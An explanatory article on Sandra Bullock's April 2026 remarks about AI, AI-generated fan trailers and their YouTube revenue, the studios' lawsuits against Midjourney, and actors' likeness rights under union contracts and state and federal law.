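# Sandra Bullock's April 2026 remarks on AI in Hollywood

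## What Bullock said, where and in answer to what

Sandra Bullock is an Oscar-winning American actor and producer known for films such as *Miss Congeniality* and *Gravity*. On Thursday 16 April 2026 she gave a public interview in New York at the CNBC Changemakers Summit, where the business news channel CNBC honours women it has chosen as "Changemakers". Late in the conversation the interviewer brought up trailers that fans had made for Bullock's next film, using artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate her. Bullock replied that AI is here and that "we have to lean into it", and she warned that some people would use it "for evil and not good". Outlets in several countries reported this as a call for Hollywood to embrace AI.

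The AI at issue is generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large numbers of examples. An AI fan trailer is an unofficial film trailer made wholly or partly with such software. Much of the argument about these trailers concerns likeness, the features that make a person recognisable, chiefly face, body and voice. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a particular real performer's face, body or voice. Good Morning America mentions one of the late Val Kilmer, for the film *As Deep as the Grave*. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that copies no particular real performer. One example is Tilly Norwood, the "AI actor" who is the subject of CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* (2026).

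A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not. In TechRadar's *'I've seen AIs of me sitting with Obama'*, George Clooney described deepfakes of himself in an invented conversation with the former president. People use "deepfake" and "digital replica" loosely. The British actors' union Equity wrote an open letter against malicious "digital replicas", which Global News reported under the headline *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes* (2026). The Bullock in the fan trailers is a digital replica and, by the literal definition, also a deepfake, though many people keep that word for fakes that deceive or harm.

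### The exchange

CNBC (2026) published an unofficial transcript of the whole talk the next day. CNBC's Julia Boorstin interviewed Bullock alongside Pam Abdy, co-chair and CEO of the Warner Bros. Motion Picture Group. Abdy was the Changemaker, and Bullock had come to support her ("this is about her today", she told the audience). Abdy's studio made *Practical Magic 2*, the sequel to a 1998 film about two sisters who are witches. Bullock and Nicole Kidman play the sisters, and both also produced the sequel. Bullock told Boorstin that she thrives more on producing than on being in front of the camera. She answered the question about AI both as an actor whose face strangers had copied and as a producer with a film to promote, sitting next to the executive who had approved it.

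AI came up during a conversation about publicity. Bullock had just joined Instagram, and Abdy was explaining how much a film gains from user-generated content (UGC), meaning material about the film that its audience makes and posts. Her examples were people dressing up to see *Barbie* and re-enacting the scene in *Sinners* where the vampires come to the door. Boorstin then said that anyone who searched for a *Practical Magic 2* trailer would find only AI-generated ones, with AI-generated versions of Bullock and Kidman.

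"We heard that yesterday," Abdy said. A colleague from the corporate side had looked for the trailer, but no official one was public yet. Warner Bros. had shown its teaser that week at CinemaCon, a trade convention for cinema owners in Las Vegas. Abdy had not watched the fans' versions. "I know it's not great, but it's also exciting," she said, without explaining what was not great about it. She said it was exciting because it meant that people wanted the film and wanted "to come and play with the movie".

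Boorstin asked Bullock whether, as an actor, she found it "weird" that people were using AI to make trailers with her image. Bullock began her reply of about 160 words by joking that "there could be worse with my image" and said she had not seen the trailers either. She had seen AI material showing her with her children, and it had made her laugh. She has kept the children's faces out of public view for years, so whoever made the pictures had apparently had to invent the faces, and she said she was "so sorry" about the choices.

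Then she became more serious. She said that AI is here and that we have to observe it, understand it and "lean into it". We have to find constructive and creative uses for it, she said, and "make it our friend rather than", but she didn't finish the sentence. She then warned that we have to be "incredibly cautious and aware" because people will use it for evil. After a word from Boorstin, she added that she did feel there was "a place for it" and that she wished "mine were better", presumably meaning the AI versions of herself. She ended by repeating that AI is here and that we "have to just be friends in some dark way".

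"Acknowledge it and understand it," Abdy interjected, and Bullock agreed. Boorstin then asked Abdy what Warner Bros.' strategy on AI was, "especially when you see things like this, like the fandom". Abdy said that on the production side AI "has to be a tool for the storytellers", and that what matters is how it will help filmmakers make better movies. She added that it was changing every day and that "we as a community" had to learn about it and move forward. She gave little detail of a strategy, naming no product, film or rule about performers, and didn't say what the studio meant to do about the trailers. Boorstin moved on to Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros., and nobody on stage mentioned AI again.

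### What Bullock left unsaid

The question to Bullock was about videos made by fans. Boorstin raised studio production only after Bullock had finished, in a follow-up question to Abdy. Bullock's line about constructive and creative use may well have been about film-making, given her profession and who was on stage with her, but she gave no examples of such use or of evil use.

Bullock also didn't say who she meant by "we". She could have meant actors, the film business, or anybody whose face is on the internet. Abdy later used a narrower phrase, "we as a community". The word "Hollywood" comes up a few times in the talk, such as when Boorstin introduces Bullock, but never in the part about AI.

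Bullock doesn't mention jobs, pay or consent either. That is a large gap if her answer is read as a position on AI in film, especially since the Hollywood unions were negotiating over AI that spring. It is less surprising in an improvised reply to a question about whether something felt weird. Her silence is poor evidence that she thinks these issues are unimportant or that she shares the unions' concerns. Her remark about her children comes closest to the issue of consent, since it concerns faces she had deliberately kept private, and she told it as a funny story.

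The headline phrase, "lean into", is also weaker in context than on its own. Bullock used it twice more in the same talk, once about trusting that things happen at the right time and once about the mistakes she expected to make on Instagram, which she was "just going to lean into". She was not expressing enthusiasm for mistakes, so she seems to use the phrase to mean something like facing what is coming without flinching. That reading fits "friends in some dark way" better than a call to adopt AI does. But in the same answer she also said that there is a place for AI and that we have to use it.

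### How the press reported it

Reports and comment followed within a day. *Sandra Bullock's Comments About A.I. Show the Danger of Ignorance* (Andrews, 2026) gave the correct place and date and was hostile, as its title suggests. Some others got the place or date wrong. No Film School's *Sandra Bullock Wants You to Make AI Your "Friend"* (2026) placed the remarks at both the CNBC summit and CinemaCon, and said she was "confronted with" the fan trailers at CinemaCon, though she told Boorstin that she had not seen them. The two events were two days and most of a continent apart. A photograph in AARP's *Sandra Bullock, 61, Is Back. She Did It Her Way* (2026) shows her at CinemaCon in Las Vegas on 14 April. Particle News' aggregated summary, *Sandra Bullock, Warner Bros. Back Cautious Embrace of AI*, wrongly dated the summit to the Friday.

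TheWrap's *Sandra Bullock Hasn't Seen Those AI Trailers for 'Practical Magic 2'* made a more consequential change, to the question itself. It reported that Boorstin asked Bullock whether it was weird to see people use her image and likeness "without her consent", but Boorstin said nothing about consent. The addition is probably true of the trailers, since there is no sign that anyone had asked Bullock's permission, but it makes her seem to be dismissing a question about permission with a joke. Particle News made the opposite error and reported that she warned about "consent risks". Far Out's *Sandra Bullock warns film industry "we have to make AI our friend"* first presented her remarks as an opinion on the use of AI in Hollywood and mentioned the trailers only afterwards.

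Several outlets also gave their own interpretation of who Bullock meant by "we". Geo News (2026) wrote that the industry "has to lean into" AI, and BusinessGhana's *Actress Sandra Bullock supports AI* said that the industry needs to. IANS's *Sandra Bullock on AI*, which relays the trade paper Deadline, said that "her fellow movie and TV professionals" must lean in. Film people are a reasonable guess, but all three articles present it as something she said. The A.V. Club's *Ignoring her time in The Net* said that Bullock agreed with Abdy about the trailers, but she was answering a different question and never called them exciting.

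Then there is what the outlets cut. Emmons, in *Sandra Bullock says we must 'befriend' AI and 'lean into it'*, printed nearly the whole answer from a separate transcription, which is useful as a check on CNBC's. The two differ in small ways. Where CNBC has Bullock seeing "the A.I., me and my kids", Emmons has an "AI meme" of them, which makes better sense, and "be friends in some dark way" becomes "befriend it in some dark way". They agree on the order and substance of what she said. Most of the other reports kept less:

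| Version | Her children | Broken-off "rather than" | "Dark way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | yes | yes | yes |
| Emmons | yes | yes | yes |
| BusinessGhana | no | yes | yes |
| Far Out | no | yes | yes |
| TheWrap | no | no | yes |
| No Film School | no | no | no |
| Geo News | no | no | no |
| The A.V. Club | no | no | no |

The cuts all make Bullock sound more at ease with AI, though newspapers often trim quotations and every one of these versions kept her warning about evil uses. On stage, she broke off after "rather than" to add the caveat. Without those two words, she finishes a sentence about making AI our friend and moves calmly to the caveat. Cutting "dark way" removes the unease from her remark about friendship. We can't know what she was about to say after "rather than"; *enemy* and *run from it* would both fit. The Express Tribune's *After Reese Witherspoon, Sandra Bullock makes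 bold AI call* (2026) in effect supplied an ending when it wrote that she had encouraged creatives to accept the technology "rather than resist it". Good Morning America was more careful, saying that she had "advocated for AI understanding" and then quoting her on leaning in and on constructive use.

Several outlets cut Bullock's remarks in a way that changed what she seems to be apologising for. In CNBC's transcript, she says "Sorry" at the end of the story about her children, apologising over pictures of them. Geo News, IANS and No Film School dropped the story but kept the "Sorry", so it comes straight after the joke about her image and she seems to be apologising for the joke. TheWrap did much the same, and none of them marked the cut.

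Bullock does not appear to have discussed AI again when the film came out in September 2026. Her long joint interview with Kidman for the Associated Press, McEwan (2026), *For Sandra Bullock and Nicole Kidman, 'Practical Magic 2' heals old wounds*, covers the first film's bad reviews, the word "witch" and the difficulty of rebuilding the sisters' house on a tight budget, but not AI. The rest of that month's coverage was also about other subjects: Fadel (2026), in *Sandra Bullock on 'Practical Magic 2'*, talked to her about the long-delayed sequel; Variety India's *Sandra Bullock recalls first Practical Magic bombing* reported from the premiere; and El-Mahmoud (2026), in *The Brutally Honest Reason Sandra Bullock Stepped Away From Rom-Coms*, wrote about her earlier career. Bullock is not known to have since finished the broken-off sentence or said whom she meant by "we".

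## AI-made fan trailers and who earns from them

One person with a home computer and a cheap subscription or two can make a trailer of the kind Boorstin described. The makers of the *Practical Magic 2* trailers are not known to have explained their methods, and programs differ in detail, but the usual procedure is this:

1. The maker collects reference pictures of the actors, such as publicity stills, red-carpet photographs and frames from earlier films.
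2. The maker writes a prompt, which is a description of the wanted shot in ordinary words: two sisters in a candlelit kitchen, say, with a storm outside.
3. An image model takes the prompt and the reference pictures and returns several stills. The maker keeps one, or rewrites the prompt and tries again.
4. A video model turns the chosen still into a few seconds of moving picture.
5. A voice-cloning program takes a recording of the actor speaking and produces new lines in an imitation of that voice. Some makers skip this step and lift dialogue from older films, or use a narrator.
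6. The maker edits the clips together with real footage, title cards and music.

The fourth step used to be the hard one, but *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), a legal complaint by Warner Bros. Discovery, the parent company of Abdy's studio, describes how little work it now takes. Midjourney, a San Francisco company, sells an image and video generator. Subscribers can make a picture, click to "animate" it into a five-second video, and then extend the video up to four times, by up to four seconds each time. The cheapest plan cost $10 a month and included 3.3 hours of fast processing. A video uses about eight minutes of that, so $10 bought roughly two dozen clips, or two minutes of raw footage. More expensive plans had no limit for customers willing to wait in a queue. Five seconds is very short for a scene in a feature film but long enough for most shots in a trailer.

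Many of these videos mix AI-generated material with clips from existing films. In April 2024, fact-checkers examined a trailer for a nonexistent James Bond film starring Henry Cavill, which had millions of views. EBU Spotlight's *Trailer for Bond film starring Henry Cavill with millions of views* reports that it combined clips from different films with AI-generated material, recognisable by blurred edges around the figure and an airbrushed look. Poor picture quality can also make a fake more convincing. Johnston, in *The Rise And Fall Of AI-Generated Trailers*, describes a fake *Jurassic World: Rebirth* trailer from December 2024 that looked as if someone had secretly filmed it in a cinema. It spread widely on X, although it shows Scarlett Johansson's character growing scales and asking whether she is turning into a dinosaur.

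### From noise to a famous face

Midjourney's generator, like many others, is a diffusion model. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* outlines how engineers train one by adding random specks, called Gaussian noise, to a picture until the original is almost unrecognisable. The model receives the noisy picture with its caption and estimates the added noise. When the estimate is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After an enormous number of pictures, the model estimates well enough to generate pictures by removing noise. It starts with only noise and removes some of it over many steps. The prompt steers each step so that the picture fits the words.

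A video model does much the same to many frames at once. Because it cleans the frames together, the face in one frame constrains the face in the next, and the person doesn't turn into someone else partway through the shot. A starting picture makes this easier because it already shows what the person looks like, and the model mainly has to add the movement.

Stars are easy to imitate with AI because they have been photographed so much. A model's training pictures are likely to include a great many captioned images of someone like Bullock, taken from every angle over several decades, so the model strongly links her name to her features. The trailer's maker can add reference pictures to fill any gaps, and her films and interviews provide hours of clean speech for imitating her voice. A model would probably have much less material on her children, whose faces she has kept private. In a related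 example with fictional characters, Midjourney produced Superman, Batman and the Flash from the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle," which names none of them, according to Warner Bros. Discovery's complaint.

### Screen Culture and KH Studio

Two YouTube channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, made a business of fake trailers. According to heise online's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers*, Screen Culture operated from India and KH Studio from Georgia, and together they had over two million subscribers and more than a billion views. Some months earlier, Tubefilter (2025) had put the views at over two billion, an unexplained difference. KH Studio made the Cavill trailer. Screen Culture's founder, Nikhil P. Chaudhari, was a keen video editor, and PetaPixel's *How Movie Studios Cash In on Fake AI Movie 'Trailers' on YouTube* (2025) says his channel produced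 trailers "on an assembly line". Film Stories' *YouTube has deleted two major channels which specialised in fake film trailers* reports that one of the channel's *Superman* trailers reached a French television station in 2024, which apparently thought it was real.

In March 2025 the trade paper Deadline published an investigation of the channels. Its main finding, as Tubefilter summarised it, was that Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Sony Pictures had claimed the advertising money from such videos instead of asking YouTube to take them down. No studio would tell Deadline why. Other outlets described the finding in stronger terms. Fast Company's *YouTube is cracking down on fake movie trailers* (2025), for example, said the studios were "quietly lobbying" YouTube for the money. The studios may have lobbied, but they don't need to, because YouTube routinely offers copyright owners the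 option of claiming this money.

Within days YouTube suspended both channels from its Partner Program, which shares advertising income with uploaders. Gizmodo's *YouTube Pauses Monetization for 2 Huge Fake Movie Trailer Accounts* attributes the suspension to the studios' cut of the revenue, which is probably a misunderstanding. TechRadar's *Hollywood studios can't make money from AI-powered fake movie trailers on YouTube* points instead to YouTube's monetization rules, which require uploaders to add something original to borrowed material and forbid them from misleading viewers or making videos for the "sole purpose of getting views".

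The channels then got their income back by labelling their videos "fan", "parody" or "concept" trailers, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Terminates Two Major AI Fake-Trailer Channels Over Misleading Practices*, but they later dropped the labels. In December 2025 YouTube permanently closed both channels. Its spokesman Jack Malon told TheWrap that once they were earning again "they reverted to clear violations of our spam and misleading metadata policies" (*YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*). Metadata here means the title, description and tags used to describe a video to viewers and the search engine.

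YouTube, then, objected to the labelling. Its *Spam Policy*, as of July 2026, covers all content, however people make it, and forbids "misleading viewers to boost content engagement". An AI trailer with an honest title does not obviously break that rule, even if it copies an actor who never agreed to appear in it. The policy protects viewers, so an actor who objects has to rely on other rules and the law on likeness.

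### Where the advertising money goes

Suppose someone uploads a fake *Practical Magic 2* trailer containing a few seconds of the 1998 film, and an advertiser pays YouTube to run an ad with it. Content ID, YouTube's automatic copyright-matching system, compares the upload with files that studios have supplied and finds the old footage. The studio can then block the video, leave it up and track its views, or claim the ad income. If it claims the income, YouTube keeps its share and sends the rest to the studio instead of the uploader.

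Bullock has no automatic share of this money. The studio's claim is based on a match with footage whose copyright it owns, although her face may be the reason people clicked. An actor's contract could in principle entitle them to something from the reuse of an old film, but no studio is known to have passed on money from a fake trailer. PetaPixel reported that SAG-AFTRA, the union of US screen actors and other performers, condemned the studios' practice as a "race to the bottom".

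Under this system, a trailer made entirely of AI images and new music may contain nothing for Content ID to match, even though it copies the actors more thoroughly than one padded with old clips. When the clips come from several films, as in the Cavill trailer, the studio with a claim on the money may not be the one whose film the trailer supposedly advertises.

The sums are unknown. Engadget acknowledged having no actual figures in *Movie studios have been making serious money from AI slop on YouTube*. Billions of views suggest a worthwhile income for two small channels. It is harder to say whether the same money mattered to three film studios, which may have valued the free publicity more. It is not known whether Warner Bros. claimed any money from the *Practical Magic 2* trailers. The trailers appeared after YouTube cut off the two channels' income in March 2025, or at least were still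 easy to find more than a year later, so other people must have been running the accounts that carried them by then. Fast Company had already named two more such channels in 2025, T Studio Movie's and Skynet Studios.

### Tribute, publicity and deception

The word "fan" suits some fake trailers much better than others. People made fake trailers for pleasure long before generative AI. *The Shining Recut* (2006), by an editor called Neochosen, rearranged scenes from Stanley Kubrick's horror film into an advertisement for a heart-warming family comedy. A year later, the comedy group CollegeHumor shot a trailer for an imaginary film of the computer game Minesweeper. *Fake and fan film trailers as incarnations of audience anticipation and desire*, a scholarly article, cites both as examples. In *Inside the strange, enthusiastic world of YouTube's fake trailer community*, MacNeill (2023) wrote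 about a small group of editors who had been making "concept trailers" for a decade. Their trailers are tributes, made with effort by people who like films, although MacNeill notes that they also fooled some viewers.

Abdy was thinking of publicity when she told CNBC that fans were "taking our assets and making them their own", which she and her co-CEO, Mike De Luca, call "participatory theater". A video can publicize a film whatever its maker's motive. But people who dress up for *Barbie* or act out a scene from *Sinners*, her examples, use their own faces and bodies, while the AI trailers use Bullock's and Kidman's. That difference matters a good deal to an actor, whose face is not a studio asset in the way that a title, a costume design or a piece of footage is.

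Some fan trailers also deceive viewers. Paste's *YouTube May Finally Be Cracking Down* describes searching for a new film and getting half a dozen videos marked "OFFICIAL TRAILER", with odd narration and disjointed footage. The harm to each viewer is usually a couple of wasted minutes, far less than the harm from scams that use copied faces to take people's money, but the viewer still didn't get what they were looking for. Changing a video's title can turn it from a tribute into a deception, which is more or less what Screen Culture and KH Studio did when they removed the word "concept". They had already lost their income once by then, which suggests that they thought honest titles drew fewer views.

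### Do the trailers show demand?

Abdy's view that the AI trailers showed "a desire" for the film has some merit. Trailer makers who live on ad revenue pick films that the public is already looking for, so the fakes are a fair sign that their makers expected an audience.

Boorstin's statement makes it a weaker sign than Abdy supposed. If a search for the trailer found only AI versions, people clicked on those because they had no alternative. Their clicks show interest in the real trailer, and perhaps none in the AI versions. Abdy's own colleague went looking for the trailer, and nothing in her account suggests that he wanted "to come and play with the movie". The number of trailers is even weaker evidence, because one person can make many of them.

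"All you will find" may have been a slight exaggeration, since search results vary from person to person and nobody is known to have recorded what the search returned that week. It was in any case true only for a short time. *"Practical Magic 2" Teaser Trailer Lacks Magic and Practicality* (Andrews, 2026) had reviewed the official teaser by 21 April, five days after the summit, and Reactor's *Practical Magic 2 Trailer Reveals the Curse Is Still There* (2026) covers the full trailer, released on 25 June. An official release doesn't remove the imitations, though. Film Stories had found an AI trailer for the series *Alien: Earth* directly beneath the real one.

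Earlier in the same conversation, Abdy had given much better evidence of demand than the AI trailers. People hold "midnight margarita" parties in honour of the first *Practical Magic* and dress as its sisters at Halloween and for bridal showers. Every Halloween, the film climbs to the top of the list on HBO Max, the company's streaming service. These people know the film and make an effort to celebrate it. Abdy was probably right that the public wanted a sequel, but the AI trailers are little evidence of that.

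### The suit against Midjourney

Warner Bros. Discovery has been far less relaxed about the companies that make the tools. In September 2025, about five months after Deadline's report, it sued Midjourney for copyright infringement, both for training on its films and programmes and for giving subscribers pictures and videos of its characters. It alleged that Midjourney had at first refused to animate many pictures of those characters, then lifted the block that August and advertised "fewer blocked jobs". The studio said this proved that Midjourney could prevent the copying and had decided not to. The complaint lists three measures that other AI companies use: leaving a studio's works out of the training data, rejecting prompts that ask for its characters, and screening the results. Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025) reports that the studio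 wants damages, Midjourney's profits from the alleged infringement and an end to the copying.

Midjourney had already made its defence in a similar suit that Disney and Universal filed in June 2025. It argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses, and that copyright "does not confer absolute control". According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney also said that its software draws on patterns and techniques, as any artist does, and that it relies on copyright owners to notify it because it cannot police tens of millions of users.

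Warner Bros. Discovery has taken money from some AI videos on YouTube and is suing Midjourney over others. These actions are consistent because in both cases the studio is defending its control over its property and the income from it. On YouTube it could remove a video or be paid for it. Midjourney offered it neither option, while earning an estimated $300 million in 2024. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they don't want to stop AI or close Midjourney down, only to stop it copying their films and programmes, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Midjourney*.

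None of this does much for actors, because the suit is about characters such as Superman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. One of its examples is a picture that Midjourney made when asked for a still of Batman from *The Dark Knight*, a live-action film, but the claim concerns the character, not the actor who played him. Even a complete victory for the studio would leave open whether anyone may generate images of Sandra Bullock that don't show a character the studio owns.

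The court has not yet decided the main questions. It has joined the case with Disney and Universal's and given the parties until 19 August 2026 to try private mediation, according to the case log in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *disney v midjourney*. No settlement has become public. Midjourney has also sought documents about the studios' own use of AI. In June 2026 the magistrate judge, A. Joel Richlin, mostly refused that request, as he considered the documents irrelevant to fair use. The judge did require the studios to hand over information about AI use that led to images and videos for consumers, Sizov writes, and Midjourney asked the court to remove that limit. It argued that the withheld documents could show the studios doing "behind closed doors" what they were suing over.

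On 29 September Richlin approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the order and notes that a July motion was still awaiting a ruling. In that motion, Midjourney asks the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, relying on *Cox*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The same three studio groups are suing MiniMax,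 a Chinese AI company. In May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss that case, finding their claims plausible at that early stage, according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* (2025).

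## Who may use an actor's face and voice

The suit against Midjourney is about a studio's characters. Three separate rights determine whether anyone can stop others from copying Sandra Bullock's face, and she holds only some of them.

Copyright protects a particular work, such as the footage of the 1998 film *Practical Magic*, and usually belongs to the studio that hired the cast and crew. A face is not a work, so copyright does not cover it. Many US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name and likeness. An actor may also have a contractual right to consent, usually through the agreement between SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP, which bargains with the unions for the major US studios and streaming services.

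| Right | Who holds it | Whom it binds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in a film | Usually the studio | Anyone who copies the film or its characters | Removal from a website, a court order, damages or the copier's profits |
| Right of publicity | The person; in some states, later the heirs | Anyone who uses the likeness commercially where state law recognises the right | Damages, sometimes profits or a court order |
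| Consent under the union contract | Performers working under the contract | Producers that have signed it | Money, through arbitration |

### What actors won in 2023

The 2023 actors' strike was partly about AI. The contract that ended it, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), contained the union's first detailed rules on digital replicas in film and television, and it covered two kinds. An "employment-based" replica was one a producer made with the performer's physical participation, typically by scanning them, for a film that had hired them. An "independently created" replica appeared in a film that had not hired the performer.

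A producer who wanted to scan an actor had to give 48 hours' notice, or tell them on hiring if there was less time. The actor had to agree in a separately signed or initialled clause. Putting the resulting replica into new scenes also required consent, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The producer then estimated how many days the actor would have needed to perform those scenes in person and paid for those days. If an actor worked for one day and the replica's scenes would have taken four more, the actor was generally due five days' pay, plus residuals, which are further payments made when a film reaches new markets. Using the replica in a different film required new consent and separate bargaining. The producer could not get that consent at hiring, except for named projects such as the parts of a trilogy.

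These protections had large exceptions. A producer did not need an actor's consent for routine post-production work, for dubbing into another language, or for changes that left a scene "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Schedule F actors, who earn a high flat fee for a whole film, had no automatic claim to extra pay. If a producer misused an actor's replica, the actor could win money in arbitration but could not use arbitration to stop the film.

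The employer owned the replica, SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), and the actor's consent limited what the employer could do with it. The power to refuse was also much more useful to a star than to an actor with three lines. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union conceded that a producer could turn down an actor who refused to be scanned. It said that producers had done this before the contract too, but less openly.

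For synthetic performers, the 2023 contract gave the union notice and a chance to bargain over payment, "if any".

### The 2026 agreement

When Bullock spoke on 16 April 2026, contract talks between SAG-AFTRA and the studios were paused while the studios negotiated with the writers. The talks resumed on 27 April and produced a tentative deal on 2 May. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, voting began on 14 May and lasted three weeks. The union's statement, *SAG-AFTRA Members 'Overwhelmingly Approve' 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026), gives the result as 91.42% to 8.58%, with a turnout of 19.25%. Fewer than 18 in every 100 eligible members therefore voted for the contract. Many who didn't vote may have been content with it, or may not have been working enough to care. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030,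 four years instead of the usual three.

The exact terms appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces parts of the union's summary. Several of them close gaps in the 2023 rules. Producers can now build a replica from a film's ordinary footage without scanning anybody. The earlier definition depended on physical participation and might not have covered such a replica, so the new agreement makes clear that the same protections apply. "Scripted" now refers only to a script the actor received by the day they last performed the scene, so a producer can't rewrite the scene afterwards and say the altered version follows the script. Pay for independently created replicas, previously open to negotiation, must now be at least the day performer's rate, plus residuals where a human performance would have earned them.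 For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need consent to use a replica for dubbing.

The union also obtained rules requiring producers to restrict access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need. Producers generally remain responsible for a replica after selling it, and they may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. If a producer sells an outside company the right to train a public AI system on actors' recorded performances, the producer must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, but does not have to pay the actors.

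A producer must now have an "articulable business reason" before asking to scan someone. This requirement is easy to meet, since "we may need to fix a shot later" would qualify. Producers don't have to disclose the reason automatically when they hire the actor. The requirement may still be useful in a dispute, because a producer who scanned a whole cast out of habit would have to explain why.

The rule about strikes is stronger. According to the union's bulletin, an actor who agreed to a use of their replica before a strike could not stop it during the strike under the 2023 contract. The new agreement forbids using a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required" and where the performer could refuse to work. As written, this covers uses the actor had already agreed to. It does not cover uses that never needed consent, such as small changes that keep to the script,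 though TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* described the ban without that limit.

### "Significant additional value"

The most disputed term concerns synthetic performers, which the agreement now calls "Synthetics". An AI-generated character counts as one only if it passes for a human, has no human voice and plays a role for which the producer has hired nobody. Producers still have to notify the union and bargain. They have now also agreed to "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A digital replica may count as human performance here, so the producer has to show that the synthetic adds something a replica could not.

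If the union believes a producer has broken these terms, it can take the case to arbitration, in which a private adjudicator makes a binding decision. The damages can exceed what a human would have earned in the role. If they were limited to that amount, a producer would have little to lose by breaking the terms.

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for something simpler. Under the proposed "Tilly Tax", a producer using a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what a member would have earned. *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, an article in TheWrap, reported that two studio sources called this a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. TheWrap also reported that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of "significant additional value".

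RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that critics within the union think the phrase is too vague to hold up and expect the studios to test it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, replies that the vagueness is a risk for the studios too, because a producer can't know in advance what an arbitrator will accept. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is a problem for producers who have already booked a soundstage. Producers usually justify synthetics by saying that a scene is too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, but he points out that a replica of a union member could do the same scene, with that member's consent and for pay.

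His argument about replicas works for stunts, but it is weaker when a producer wants a face that nobody has seen before, or a lead who never ages or asks for more money. The hardest question is whether saving money counts as value. The words "to the motion picture" suggest that the film must be better, but a small producer could reply that the film could not be made without the saving. An arbitrator will have to settle this, and no decision on it is known so far. If the early decisions go badly for actors, the union cannot strike over AI in response until 2030.

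The Tilly Tax would also have had a weakness, because a producer willing to pay it could have used as many synthetics as it liked. An uncertain penalty may well restrain a cautious studio better than a known fee, but it is less likely to restrain a producer who is sure the synthetic is worth it.

### California and New York

In March 2026, Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). Bargaining has been faster than Congress, but a union can bargain only with employers. In the United States, mostly state law covers everyone else.

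California's main statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, forbids knowingly using someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell things, without their consent or, for a child, the consent of a parent or guardian. The injured person can recover $750 or their actual losses, whichever is more, plus the profits from the use. California's courts also recognise an older, judge-made right that covers somewhat more, including imitations of a famous singer's voice.

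Two newer California laws deal with replicas directly, and SAG-AFTRA sponsored both. Assembly Bill 2602, in force since January 2025, covers contract terms that let an employer use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done themselves. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent them. New York has a very similar rule. Under Assembly Bill 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a deceased performer into a film or recording without the estate's consent may owe at least $10,000. Jodi Long, a vice president of the union, told state senators that people should be free to die without becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet", in testimony that SAG-AFTRA published.

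In New York, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The person can ask a court to stop the use and award damages. A separate section protects performers for 40 years after death if they lived in New York when they died. The state also recently passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. According to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it at the union's New York office, and a similar bill, SB 1050, was before California's legislature in spring 2026.

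These statutes also affect people outside the union. Lawyers at a July 2026 round table reported that many of them already write non-union replica agreements to meet the strictest states' rules, even where no such law applies yet (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). That makes sense for a company that wants to show the same film in every state.

### The NO FAKES bill

Federal law covers sexual deepfakes but gives people no general right over their likeness. The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would give everyone, famous or not, the right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not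 licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

The duty on platforms is probably the most important part for fan videos. An actor who sues an anonymous uploader in another country may never collect damages, while a platform is easier to find and has a legal department that can respond.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean have introduced a version in the House of Representatives. Neither chamber is known to have passed the bill by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

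### Parody, comment and news

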